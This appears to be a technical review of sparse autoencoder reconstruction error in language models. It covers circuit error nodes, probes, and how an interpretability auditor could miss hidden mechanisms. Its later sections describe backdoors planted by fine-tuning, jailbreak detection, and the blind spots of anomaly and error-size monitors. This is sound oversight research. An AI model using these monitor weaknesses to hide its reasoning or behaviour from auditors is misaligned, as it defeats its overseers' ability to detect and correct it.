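The obvious objection is that a random direction is too easy on the model. For a small error $\delta$, the KL is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$, where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) describes how strongly the output depends on each direction of the activation. For errors of length $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, the average is about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}F}{d} \ \text{ for isotropic errors}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}\ \text{ for errors with the activations' covariance } \Sigma.$$

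The second is larger if the model is most sensitive in the directions where its activations vary most. Suppose half of the model's dimensions had no effect on its output and the rest had equal effects. A random vector would have half its squared length in the dimensions with no effect, so an error of the same length confined to the others would cause twice as much KL. For this to produce Gurnee's whole gap, between 55% and 78% of a random vector's squared length would have to lie in dimensions with no effect.

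Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2 is much less sensitive to isotropic random directions than to random directions with realistic covariance. Their baseline was flawed because it moved each activation towards another one, along $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$, which partly erases the original activation as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. In one version both were real activations, and in the other both were random draws with the covariance of real activations.

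Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE reconstructions do much more damage than isotropic random points, but most of the gap disappeared when they used the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with various L0 values caused nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched directions. At other layers, the two were generally closer than SAEs and isotropic random points had been, but with considerable variation that they don't explain.

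So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size, at least in GPT-2. They may still contain things the model uses. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real ones is

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big]\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its size. On this view the error does about as much damage as an arbitrary mixture of features of the same length. But the covariance-matched random draws did almost the same damage without containing any sparse features. The average KL can't distinguish missing features from noise that is spread across directions in the same way as the activations.

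The new baselines also match the covariance of the activations rather than that of the errors, and the two can be very different. Delisle and Tan found that the direction with most of the activation variance holds less than 0.3% of the reconstruction error. A better control would use the SAE's own error from another token, which would have a realistic spread but no connection to the current text.

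A large error can also have little effect on the model's output. End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues introduced, learn to preserve that output instead of the model's activations. They typically leave a large error but cause little KL divergence in the output. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error directions of these SAEs, the output changed little until the move was about 50 units long, compared with a typical distance of 82 between two activations. The model can apparently lose much of an activation in some directions with little effect on its predictions. This favours the noise account for part of the error, although an end-to-end SAE might also reach the same output through a different computation. Dictionaries trained on what an earlier layer fails to predict similarly left more variance unexplained but disrupted the model less.

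### Why an error along true feature directions might hurt more

A high KL could even be a good sign for an SAE. A network with many features in superposition has to tolerate interference between them, perhaps by treating small values along a feature's direction as zero. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only 3.6% of its length along any one feature's direction, while an error made of 50 perpendicular features in equal amounts has 14% of its length along each. A threshold between these two values would filter out most of the random vector but none of the SAE's error. An SAE that had learned the right directions but got the sizes slightly wrong would then raise the KL more than random noise of the same length.

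Heimersheim and Mendel report evidence for this kind of tolerance. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the output hardly changed for the first 40 degrees, a flat region they call an activation plateau. When they started from a random point instead, the output changed immediately. A later study, *Activation plateaus*, found that plateaus disappear when MLP outputs are frozen but not when attention outputs are, which fits the idea of thresholds inside MLPs. But plateaus don't require superposition, since any network that behaves correctly despite small variations in its input and reads information along fixed directions should have them.

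They also found that moves towards other real activations left the plateau sooner than moves towards random ones, as the argument implies. But Lee and Heimersheim later found hardly any difference between real and random directions once neither involved subtracting the original activation, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in it. The argument also doesn't fit Gurnee's results well. If it were the whole explanation, nearly every reconstruction should have done more damage than nearly every random vector, but many did about average damage.

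*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents. These behaved more like real activations when the latents had realistic statistics and geometry, but they still had no plateaus. Real activations must therefore have some property that affects the model's behavior and that these mixtures lack. That property could be in the reconstruction error or in how latents combine.

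### Error nodes in circuits

An average over all text also hides what the error does in a particular computation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trace such computations by treating latents as parts of the model and mapping the causal connections between them. They add the reconstruction error at each location as an unlabelled component, called an error node, because latents alone would not reproduce the model's activations.

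To find which nodes matter for a behaviour, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a metric $m$, such as the log probability of "have" minus that of "has". A node's indirect effect is the change in the metric when they give the node its value from the second input while the model processes the first:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

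Running the model once per node would be too slow, so they estimate these effects from gradients and keep the nodes with the largest. They then set every node outside the resulting circuit $C$ to its average value and measure how much of the behaviour survives. This is the circuit's faithfulness,

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average.

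On subject-verb agreement tasks, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. These counts slightly understate how much is needed, because each error node counts as one node even though it contains a whole vector. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted both models, while removing those for MLP and attention outputs did less harm. As in Gurnee's test, errors matter most where the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's entire state.

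The errors were necessary for the task but not sufficient. Marks and colleagues destroyed the models' performance by removing only a few nodes from a circuit, even though they left every error node in place. If the errors had contained a complete second mechanism for choosing the verb, that mechanism should have kept working.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which also use error nodes, but for the outputs of MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. Without the error terms, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones where the original model's most likely token was correct but had a probability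 below 80%. Errors in early layers can compound in later ones.

To analyse a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error node and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, and a latent's input is the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. If labelled nodes contribute 7 to a latent and error nodes contribute 3, then 30% of its input is unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show where that 30% comes from. The match is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the graph has the right mechanism, which they test separately with interventions.

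According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, error nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the influence in these graphs, especially when prompts are complex, rare or unlike the training data. If so, the graphs are least complete for the model's behaviour on such prompts, which someone looking for surprises would most want to understand.

### Errors in a subject–verb circuit

The same post contains the most detailed study of what error nodes do. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after a relative clause. For example, "The girls that the assistants hate" should continue with a plural verb such as "go". The model's layers are numbered 0 to 25, and the SAEs came from Gemma Scope.

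The denominator of the faithfulness score is close to zero when the model gives the right and wrong verbs similar probabilities, and a few such sentences can distort the average. Keeping only the 16,433 sentences, out of 50,538, on which the model gave the right verb a clearly higher probability lowered the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on roughly half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest, so few sentences had a faithfulness near the average.

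In the circuit Marks and colleagues published for this task, error nodes became more important up to layer 17, where one strongly influenced a "plural subject" latent at layer 18. After that their importance dropped sharply. Kutsyk and colleagues guessed that the errors hold intermediate steps in computing that latent. To test this, they set the residual-stream error nodes at the last word to their average values in all but the final two layers, then restored some latents to their original values.

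| Latents restored, in order of estimated importance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top latent at layer 18 | About the same |
| About 25 at layer 18 | Up to 0.6 |
| About 25 in layers 18–19 | Roughly 0.75–0.85 |
| As few as 3, in layers 16–21 | About 1 |

Most of what the errors contributed reached the verb through a small number of latents, which the SAEs had already learned, so the guess about a single latent was wrong. Someone who read only the labels at layers 18 to 21 would see that the model had identified a plural subject, but not how it had done so.

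A successful restoration is weaker evidence than a failed one would have been, because the restored latents carry the information the model needs to choose the verb and could rescue its performance even if the errors normally also act through some other route. In another experiment, errors were removed from four consecutive layers at a time. Removing them from layers 14 to 17 had the largest effect, and removing them from windows that began at layer 18 or later had very little. This makes a separate route through the later errors less likely, though other components of a model can compensate for a removed one and hide its importance.

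The errors in the final two layers behaved differently. Removing the error at the last layer did damage that no restoration could undo. The error at layer 24 had a negative effect, meaning that patching it made the correct verb less likely. The authors have no explanation for this.

### Computation spread over several layers

Kutsyk and colleagues favour an explanation called cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic. A model may split one step of a computation over several layers, each of which adds part of the result to the residual stream. The result would be complete only after the last of these layers, so SAEs at earlier layers would have no complete feature to find.

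A part-built feature could end up in the error because it is still too small. Suppose that three successive layers each add 1 to the size of a "plural subject" feature, so that its squared size is 1, then 4, then 9. If the weakest latent in the SAE's budget reduces the squared error by 2, the SAE will leave the feature in the error after the first layer and include it from the second onwards. In this example, the error contains an ordinary direction that is still too weak for the SAE to include. The authors suspect that some intermediate steps don't correspond to any property of the input, in which case they would be hard to label even if an SAE captured them.

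Anthropic's evidence for the idea is that many crosscoder latents grow gradually over several layers instead of appearing at one. But a feature that one layer creates and later layers amplify would show the same gradual growth. The authors tried to train a crosscoder to test this on the verb circuit, but too many of its latents stopped activating. They propose finding crosscoder latents that peak at layers 18 and 19 and checking whether the strength of these latents in earlier layers follows the importance of the error nodes there.

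There are at least three other readings of the results.

The errors may contain features that the SAEs failed to learn. Kutsyk and colleagues find this odd, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss something as common as whether a subject is singular or plural. A commenter on the post suggested that the features might be weak and need several dimensions. Learning them would then use up several latents while reducing the error very little, so every SAE with a similar budget would leave them out.

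The errors may also contain redundant mechanisms, left over from earlier in training and still slightly useful. The authors consider this more likely than the errors simply containing features the autoencoder missed, but removing the errors did more damage than losing a backup would explain.

The content of the errors may not matter. Removing them may push the activation away from what the model normally encounters, so that later layers fail to compute the latents they otherwise would. The authors object that patching in the error from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number makes the other form of the verb more likely, so the errors must contain something specific to the sentence. This is a good objection, but it doesn't prove that the errors contain missing features, because a "plural" latent whose activation is too small would also leave information about number in the error.

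### Reading properties from the error

The other half of the study looked for logical combinations of features in the error. In theory, an MLP can compute such combinations of many features and store each result in its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the rest. Hua suspected that an SAE would miss these combinations because each one is weak and rarely active.

To test this, Hua trained linear probes at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B on statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". The probes had to detect whether Alice was speaking, whether the statement contained "not" and whether it was true, as well as the exclusive-or (XOR) of each pair, which holds when exactly one of the two properties does. At first the XORs were easier to read from the error than from the reconstruction, as the hypothesis predicted. But the three basic properties were too, and they even seemed easier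 to read from the error than from the full activation.

This advantage over the full activation came from the training method. The probes were sensitive to the norm of their input vectors, and the error's norm is about half the activation's. In later tests on other datasets, Hua used logistic regression instead, and the probes trained on the full activation performed best. So the study provides no good evidence that derived features collect in the error.

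The probes' high accuracy on new statements is evidence against the view that the error is only unused noise, because a probe for truth should do little better than chance on noise. Poorly tuned training might change which input looks best, but it wouldn't produce that accuracy from pure noise. What the probes detect may still come from the SAE's own mistakes. Hua also tried to steer the model's judgement of whether statements were true, and the direction found in the error worked less well than the others. The error can contain information in a form that has little influence on the model.

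### An experiment that would separate the readings

The commenter on the post also proposed repeating the restoration experiment separately for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. This would involve fitting a linear map $B$ at each layer to predict the error from the activation $x$, removing either $Bx$ or the rest of the error, and then restoring the same 25 or so latents. If removing the linear part caused most of the damage and restoring the latents repaired it, weak or partly built features would be the most likely explanation. If removing the nonlinear part caused most of the damage, the SAE's own mistakes would be a more likely explanation. The comparison would have to account for the size of each part, because Engels and colleagues found that each affects the model's overall loss roughly in proportion to its size.

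The result could still be ambiguous, because a weak feature for grammatical number that overlaps with much stronger features would fall mostly in the nonlinear part of the error. Swapping errors between sentences would help. If an error from another sentence with the same number preserved the right verb, and one from a sentence with the opposite number reversed it, the model would be using the error's information about number. If both swaps did equal damage, the errors would more likely be correcting details specific to each activation. Repeating the swaps after refitting the latents' values to each activation, with the dictionary unchanged, would show whether the information about number was in the error because the latents had the wrong values.

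## What each account means for detecting hidden mechanisms

An auditor who inspects a model through an SAE needs to know whether anything important could be happening outside the labelled latents. The auditor can't tell this from the FVU, because a signal can account for very little variance and still be easy to read.

### How little variance a signal needs

Take an activation with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, and spread a total variance of 1 evenly over them. Each direction then has 0.043% of the variance. Now add a yes/no signal along one direction, positive for yes and negative for no, with 0.1% of the variance. The signal has a size of 0.032, and the background along the same direction has a standard deviation of 0.021. A linear reader that checks only the sign along this direction is right with probability

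$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{n\,d\,p}\,\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $p$ is the signal's share of the variance and $n$ is the number of independent tokens that the reader averages. For a single token, this comes to 94%. With ten tokens, the reader makes a mistake less than once in a million tries.

Losing this signal completely would raise an SAE's FVU by only 0.1 percentage points, so an FVU of 20% could include 200 lost signals of this size.

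In real activations, the background varies by direction. Along a direction with ten times the average background, the reader would get only 68% of single tokens right. Tokens from the same text also aren't independent, so averaging helps less than the formula implies. But the signal would be easier to read along a direction with less background than average, so the FVU still puts no useful limit on how much information the error contains. The model's later layers also read activations through linear maps, so they could use any signal that a linear probe can find.

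### Evidence that the error contains useful information

A membership-inference attack tries to find out whether a document was in a model's training data. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested whether SAEs preserve the evidence that such attacks rely on. It split activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, and trained a detector on each part. In controlled experiments with Pythia models, using the reconstruction weakened detection, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. Detectors did better on the error than on the reconstruction across ten combinations of model and SAE, from six architecture families. Differences in norm, length and vocabulary didn't explain the pattern, and neither did chance, according to a test with shuffled labels.

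Privacy and safety methods that suppress unwanted behaviour by removing or adjusting latents could leave the evidence of training in place. Several accounts could explain the result. An SAE trained before the fine-tuning would have no latents for anything new that the fine-tuning added, and any sparse code would tend to drop a faint trace spread over many directions. The model may not use the trace, in which case the trace would not be part of a mechanism, but it would still be a privacy risk because an attacker only has to read it.

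Smith and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect harmful intent in a user's request, a task closer to what a safety auditor would want. They trained the probes at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (additions designed to get past a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and some harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

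On these new prompts, a probe trained on the full activation had an AUC of 0.999, so it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower, so it got about one pair in twenty wrong. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data only reduced the gap to 0.039. On prompts similar to the training set, the gap was just 0.002, so an auditor who tested only on those would have found almost nothing wrong.

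Probes that used only a few latents also did worse on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them poorly. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, so that the successful probe combines many other concepts. Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that sparse probes don't test whether an SAE's decomposition is complete, because even a perfect SAE might not make them generalise better than ordinary probes. This objection is fair for the probes on a few latents, but the probe on the reconstruction could use all of them. It would have matched the probe on the activation if the reconstruction had been perfect, so the information it lacked must involve the error.

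None of this shows that the model uses the information. Another commenter in the same discussion as Marks reported that linear probes classify well but that steering with the directions they find, or ablating them, doesn't work. The difference between the average activations of two classes worked better for changing behaviour. An auditor needs to change something in the error and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected before calling it a mechanism.

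### Why a small error is no assurance

A small reconstruction error can also mislead an auditor into trusting an SAE. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test with common and rare features, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features.

Both can be true because the features differ so widely in frequency. The most common were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000, with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half accounts for only 0.7%. An SAE could miss the rarest 1,600 of the 3,200 features and lose less than 1% of the variance. A mechanism that depends on one of those features would be invisible in the dictionary, and nobody could tell from the FVU that it was missing.

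Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't guarantee the right latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder whose decoder $W$ has perpendicular columns of length 1. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

so the decoder $WQ$ reconstructs every input exactly as $W$ does. But the rotation can spread one feature over several latents. Suppose two independent features with equal variance each have their own latent. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each latent has a correlation of only 0.71 with each feature, although a probe that reads both latents loses nothing. The sparsity constraint in an SAE usually discourages such mixtures, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. Still, the synthetic test shows that the constraint isn't always enough.

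Good labels aren't much of a safeguard either. Korznikov and colleagues also scored their Gemma 2 2B SAE whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. It got 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the unrestricted SAE. It got 0.69 against 0.72 on how well a few latents identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model. An auditor could hardly tell the two dictionaries apart from these scores.

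Ma and colleagues show how a plausible label can mislead. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected latents that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. Adding a few associated tokens to non-reasoning text was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of these latents. For the rest, they used a language model to write non-reasoning text that activated the latents, and to paraphrase reasoning so that it no longer did. An auditor who labelled such a latent "reasoning" would detect reasoning in text that had none and miss reasoning that was worded unusually.

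### What an auditor would miss under each account

| If the error consists of | Someone who reads only the latents misses | The most suitable tool | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused noise | Nothing that affects the model | Swapping or removing the error and checking behaviour | A weak signal that the test was too coarse to detect |
| The SAE's own mistakes | Features whose latents are off or have the wrong value | Linear probe on the raw activation | Properties that nobody thought to probe for |
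| Absent features | Rare properties, and mechanisms that depend on them | Larger dictionary, trained on relevant text | Features too rare to appear often in that text |
| Dense directions | Information present on nearly every token | Principal components of the error, then linear probes | Weak directions, and directions whose meaning changes with context |
| Multidimensional features | The variable that several latents describe together | Subspace analysis | Variables whose values nobody knows |
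| Non-linear representations | Information that no direction carries | Non-linear probe of a restricted form | Codes of a form that nobody has tried |

If the error is noise that the model doesn't use, an auditor can safely ignore it. But assuming this too early is dangerous, because many weak signals together can look like noise.

The SAE's own mistakes can mislead an auditor. If a correctly labelled latent stays off when its feature is present, the auditor will conclude that the feature is absent. A linear probe on the raw activation avoids this problem because it bypasses the encoder. For harmful intent, such a probe took less compute and was more accurate than any detector Smith and colleagues built from the latents.

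Enlarging the dictionary doesn't help much with absent features if the training data contains few examples of them. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, in which a feature active on one token in ten million would appear only about 50 times. Training on text chosen for the behaviour in question should help more.

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can also look directly for what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained on the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. The models had been fine-tuned to write insecure code when a certain year appeared in the prompt, and the SAE isolated this planted behaviour better. Subtraction removes most of what the two models share, so even a small change can make up much of what the SAE has to reconstruct. But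 the method only finds changes between the two versions, so it can't find a mechanism that was already in the earlier one.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, suits dense directions. In the example with an evenly spread background, it would find the 0.1% signal first, because that direction has 3.3 times the variance of any other. In real activations, many directions probably have more variance than the signal. Applying the analysis to the error instead should help, since the reconstruction already contains most of the strong directions. The auditor would still have to work out what each direction means, and a fixed label may not describe a direction that behaves like the context-binding latents in Gemma 2.

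Sparse autoencoders seem to mostly capture multidimensional features in their reconstruction, so the risk is that an auditor sees the individual latents that represent a variable without recognising the variable. Subspace analysis can recover the variable if the auditor knows its value for each token. Otherwise the auditor has to group the latents, and the available methods for doing so are unreliable.

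Non-linear representations would be the hardest to find, because neither a linear probe nor a larger dictionary would be enough. An unrestricted non-linear probe can find properties that the model never computed, so the auditor has to guess what form the representation takes and restrict the probe to that form. The probe can then only find representations that match the guess.

Most of these tools require the auditor to know what to look for. Even then, a probe may fail on new kinds of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a question was answerable. Probes on raw activations did better than SAE latents when tested on the dataset used for training, but the probes' accuracy varied widely on other datasets. The near-perfect result for harmful intent may therefore not be typical.

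Researchers hoped that SAEs would reveal properties nobody had thought to look for, and the DeepMind team still considers such discovery the most promising use of SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods did about as well as SAEs at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. Reconstruction error is a bigger problem for discovery than for probing, because an auditor can train a probe for a property that the dictionary lacks, but can't discover that property by reading the dictionary.

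How much an incomplete dictionary matters depends on what interpretability is for. Marks thinks only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. More comes from overseeing what a model is thinking when no available data isolates the part of interest. For example, an auditor may want to tell whether a model gives the answer it believes or the one it expects a human to believe. Incompleteness would hurt this use too, because an auditor using latents needs the dictionary to have latents for both.

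### Whether the size of the error can serve as an alarm

An auditor who can't interpret the error could still monitor its size. If an unusual input activates features that the dictionary lacks, the error should grow, which would tell the auditor to look more closely. This can only work for error that is present on some inputs and absent on others. A dense direction missing from the dictionary adds to the error on nearly every token, so there may be no rise to notice.

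A single missing feature would also be hard to detect from the size of the error alone. Suppose the error normally accounts for 20% of the activation's variance, and a missing feature adds 0.1 percentage points when it's active. The error's squared length then rises by half a percent. If the rest of the error were isotropic noise in 2,304 dimensions, its squared length would already vary by about 3% from token to token, and real errors probably vary more. An alarm based on size would therefore work only when many missing features were active at once or one was very strong.

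This may happen when the whole input is unlike the SAE's training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested such inputs with a score that combines the size of the error with how unusual the active latents are:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that latent was active in training. A latent active on 10% of tokens has a weight of 2.2, and one active on 0.1% has a weight of 6.9.

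They trained a small GPT-2-style model with 25 million parameters on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. When 80% of words had a typo, the score separated altered from clean stories with an AUC of 0.999. At 20%, the AUC was 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance (which measures how far an activation is from the average, allowing for how activations usually vary) and 0.573 for an entropy score. The scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data contained plenty of typos.

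These results don't show how much the reconstruction error contributes to the score. In the formula, the error term should be about 1 for a typical training activation, but clean stories scored 528 on average. Unless Suresh and colleagues measured the two errors in different units, nearly all of the score comes from the latents. They describe the two terms as similar in scale, which doesn't fit these numbers.

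Their jailbreak detector relied on the number of active latents, not on the reconstruction error. It distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B with 67.8% accuracy, which is better than chance but too low for an auditor to depend on. They used SAEs with an L1 penalty because the number of active latents has to be free to vary. A TopK SAE fixes that number, so the error might be a more useful warning there.

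False alarms would be another problem if hidden mechanisms are rarely active. At one of the thresholds that Suresh and colleagues tried, the score flagged 98.2% of stories with typos in 80% of words and 0.9% of clean ones. If one input in 10,000 were abnormal, there would be about 90 false alarms for every abnormal input detected, even with abnormalities this obvious.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) gives some direct support for using the error. It used the FVU to decide when to steer an image model through SAE latents. The rule mostly turned steering off where the SAE reconstructed activations poorly and steering would have hurt accuracy, and it kept most of the benefit of steering where reconstruction was good. A large error can therefore indicate that an SAE doesn't suit an input, even if it doesn't reveal a particular mechanism.

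But the latents may be enough for detecting unusual inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) ignored the error and compared an image's active latents with the average for the class the model predicted. With a vision transformer, their method detected images of unfamiliar kinds with an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With an older type of network, the lead was only 0.896 to 0.893.

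A normal reconstruction error doesn't rule out a problem either. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies well, even far outside the training data, and therefore miss them completely. *DSReg* (2026) describes a related problem in models that predict how an environment will change. If such a model has the wrong form, its error is large and variable even on normal data, which can mask an abnormal event. An SAE that regularly leaves 20% of the variance unexplained has a similar problem.

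An auditor could reduce this ordinary variation by predicting the error's squared length from the activation, as Engels and colleagues did with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95. An alarm could then use only the difference between the actual squared length and the one expected on ordinary text. The standard deviation of this difference would be between 22% and 55% of the original. This would work only if the prediction didn't also account for the errors that the auditor wants to catch.

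The closest tests to an audit for hidden behaviour used models that researchers had trained to behave oddly in certain contexts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors based on the models' internal states. Some did well on particular tasks, but on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, several had an average AUC of only 0.52 to 0.63 across layers. One reached 0.81 when it combined layers. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that detectors based on SAE latents performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. It concludes that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.
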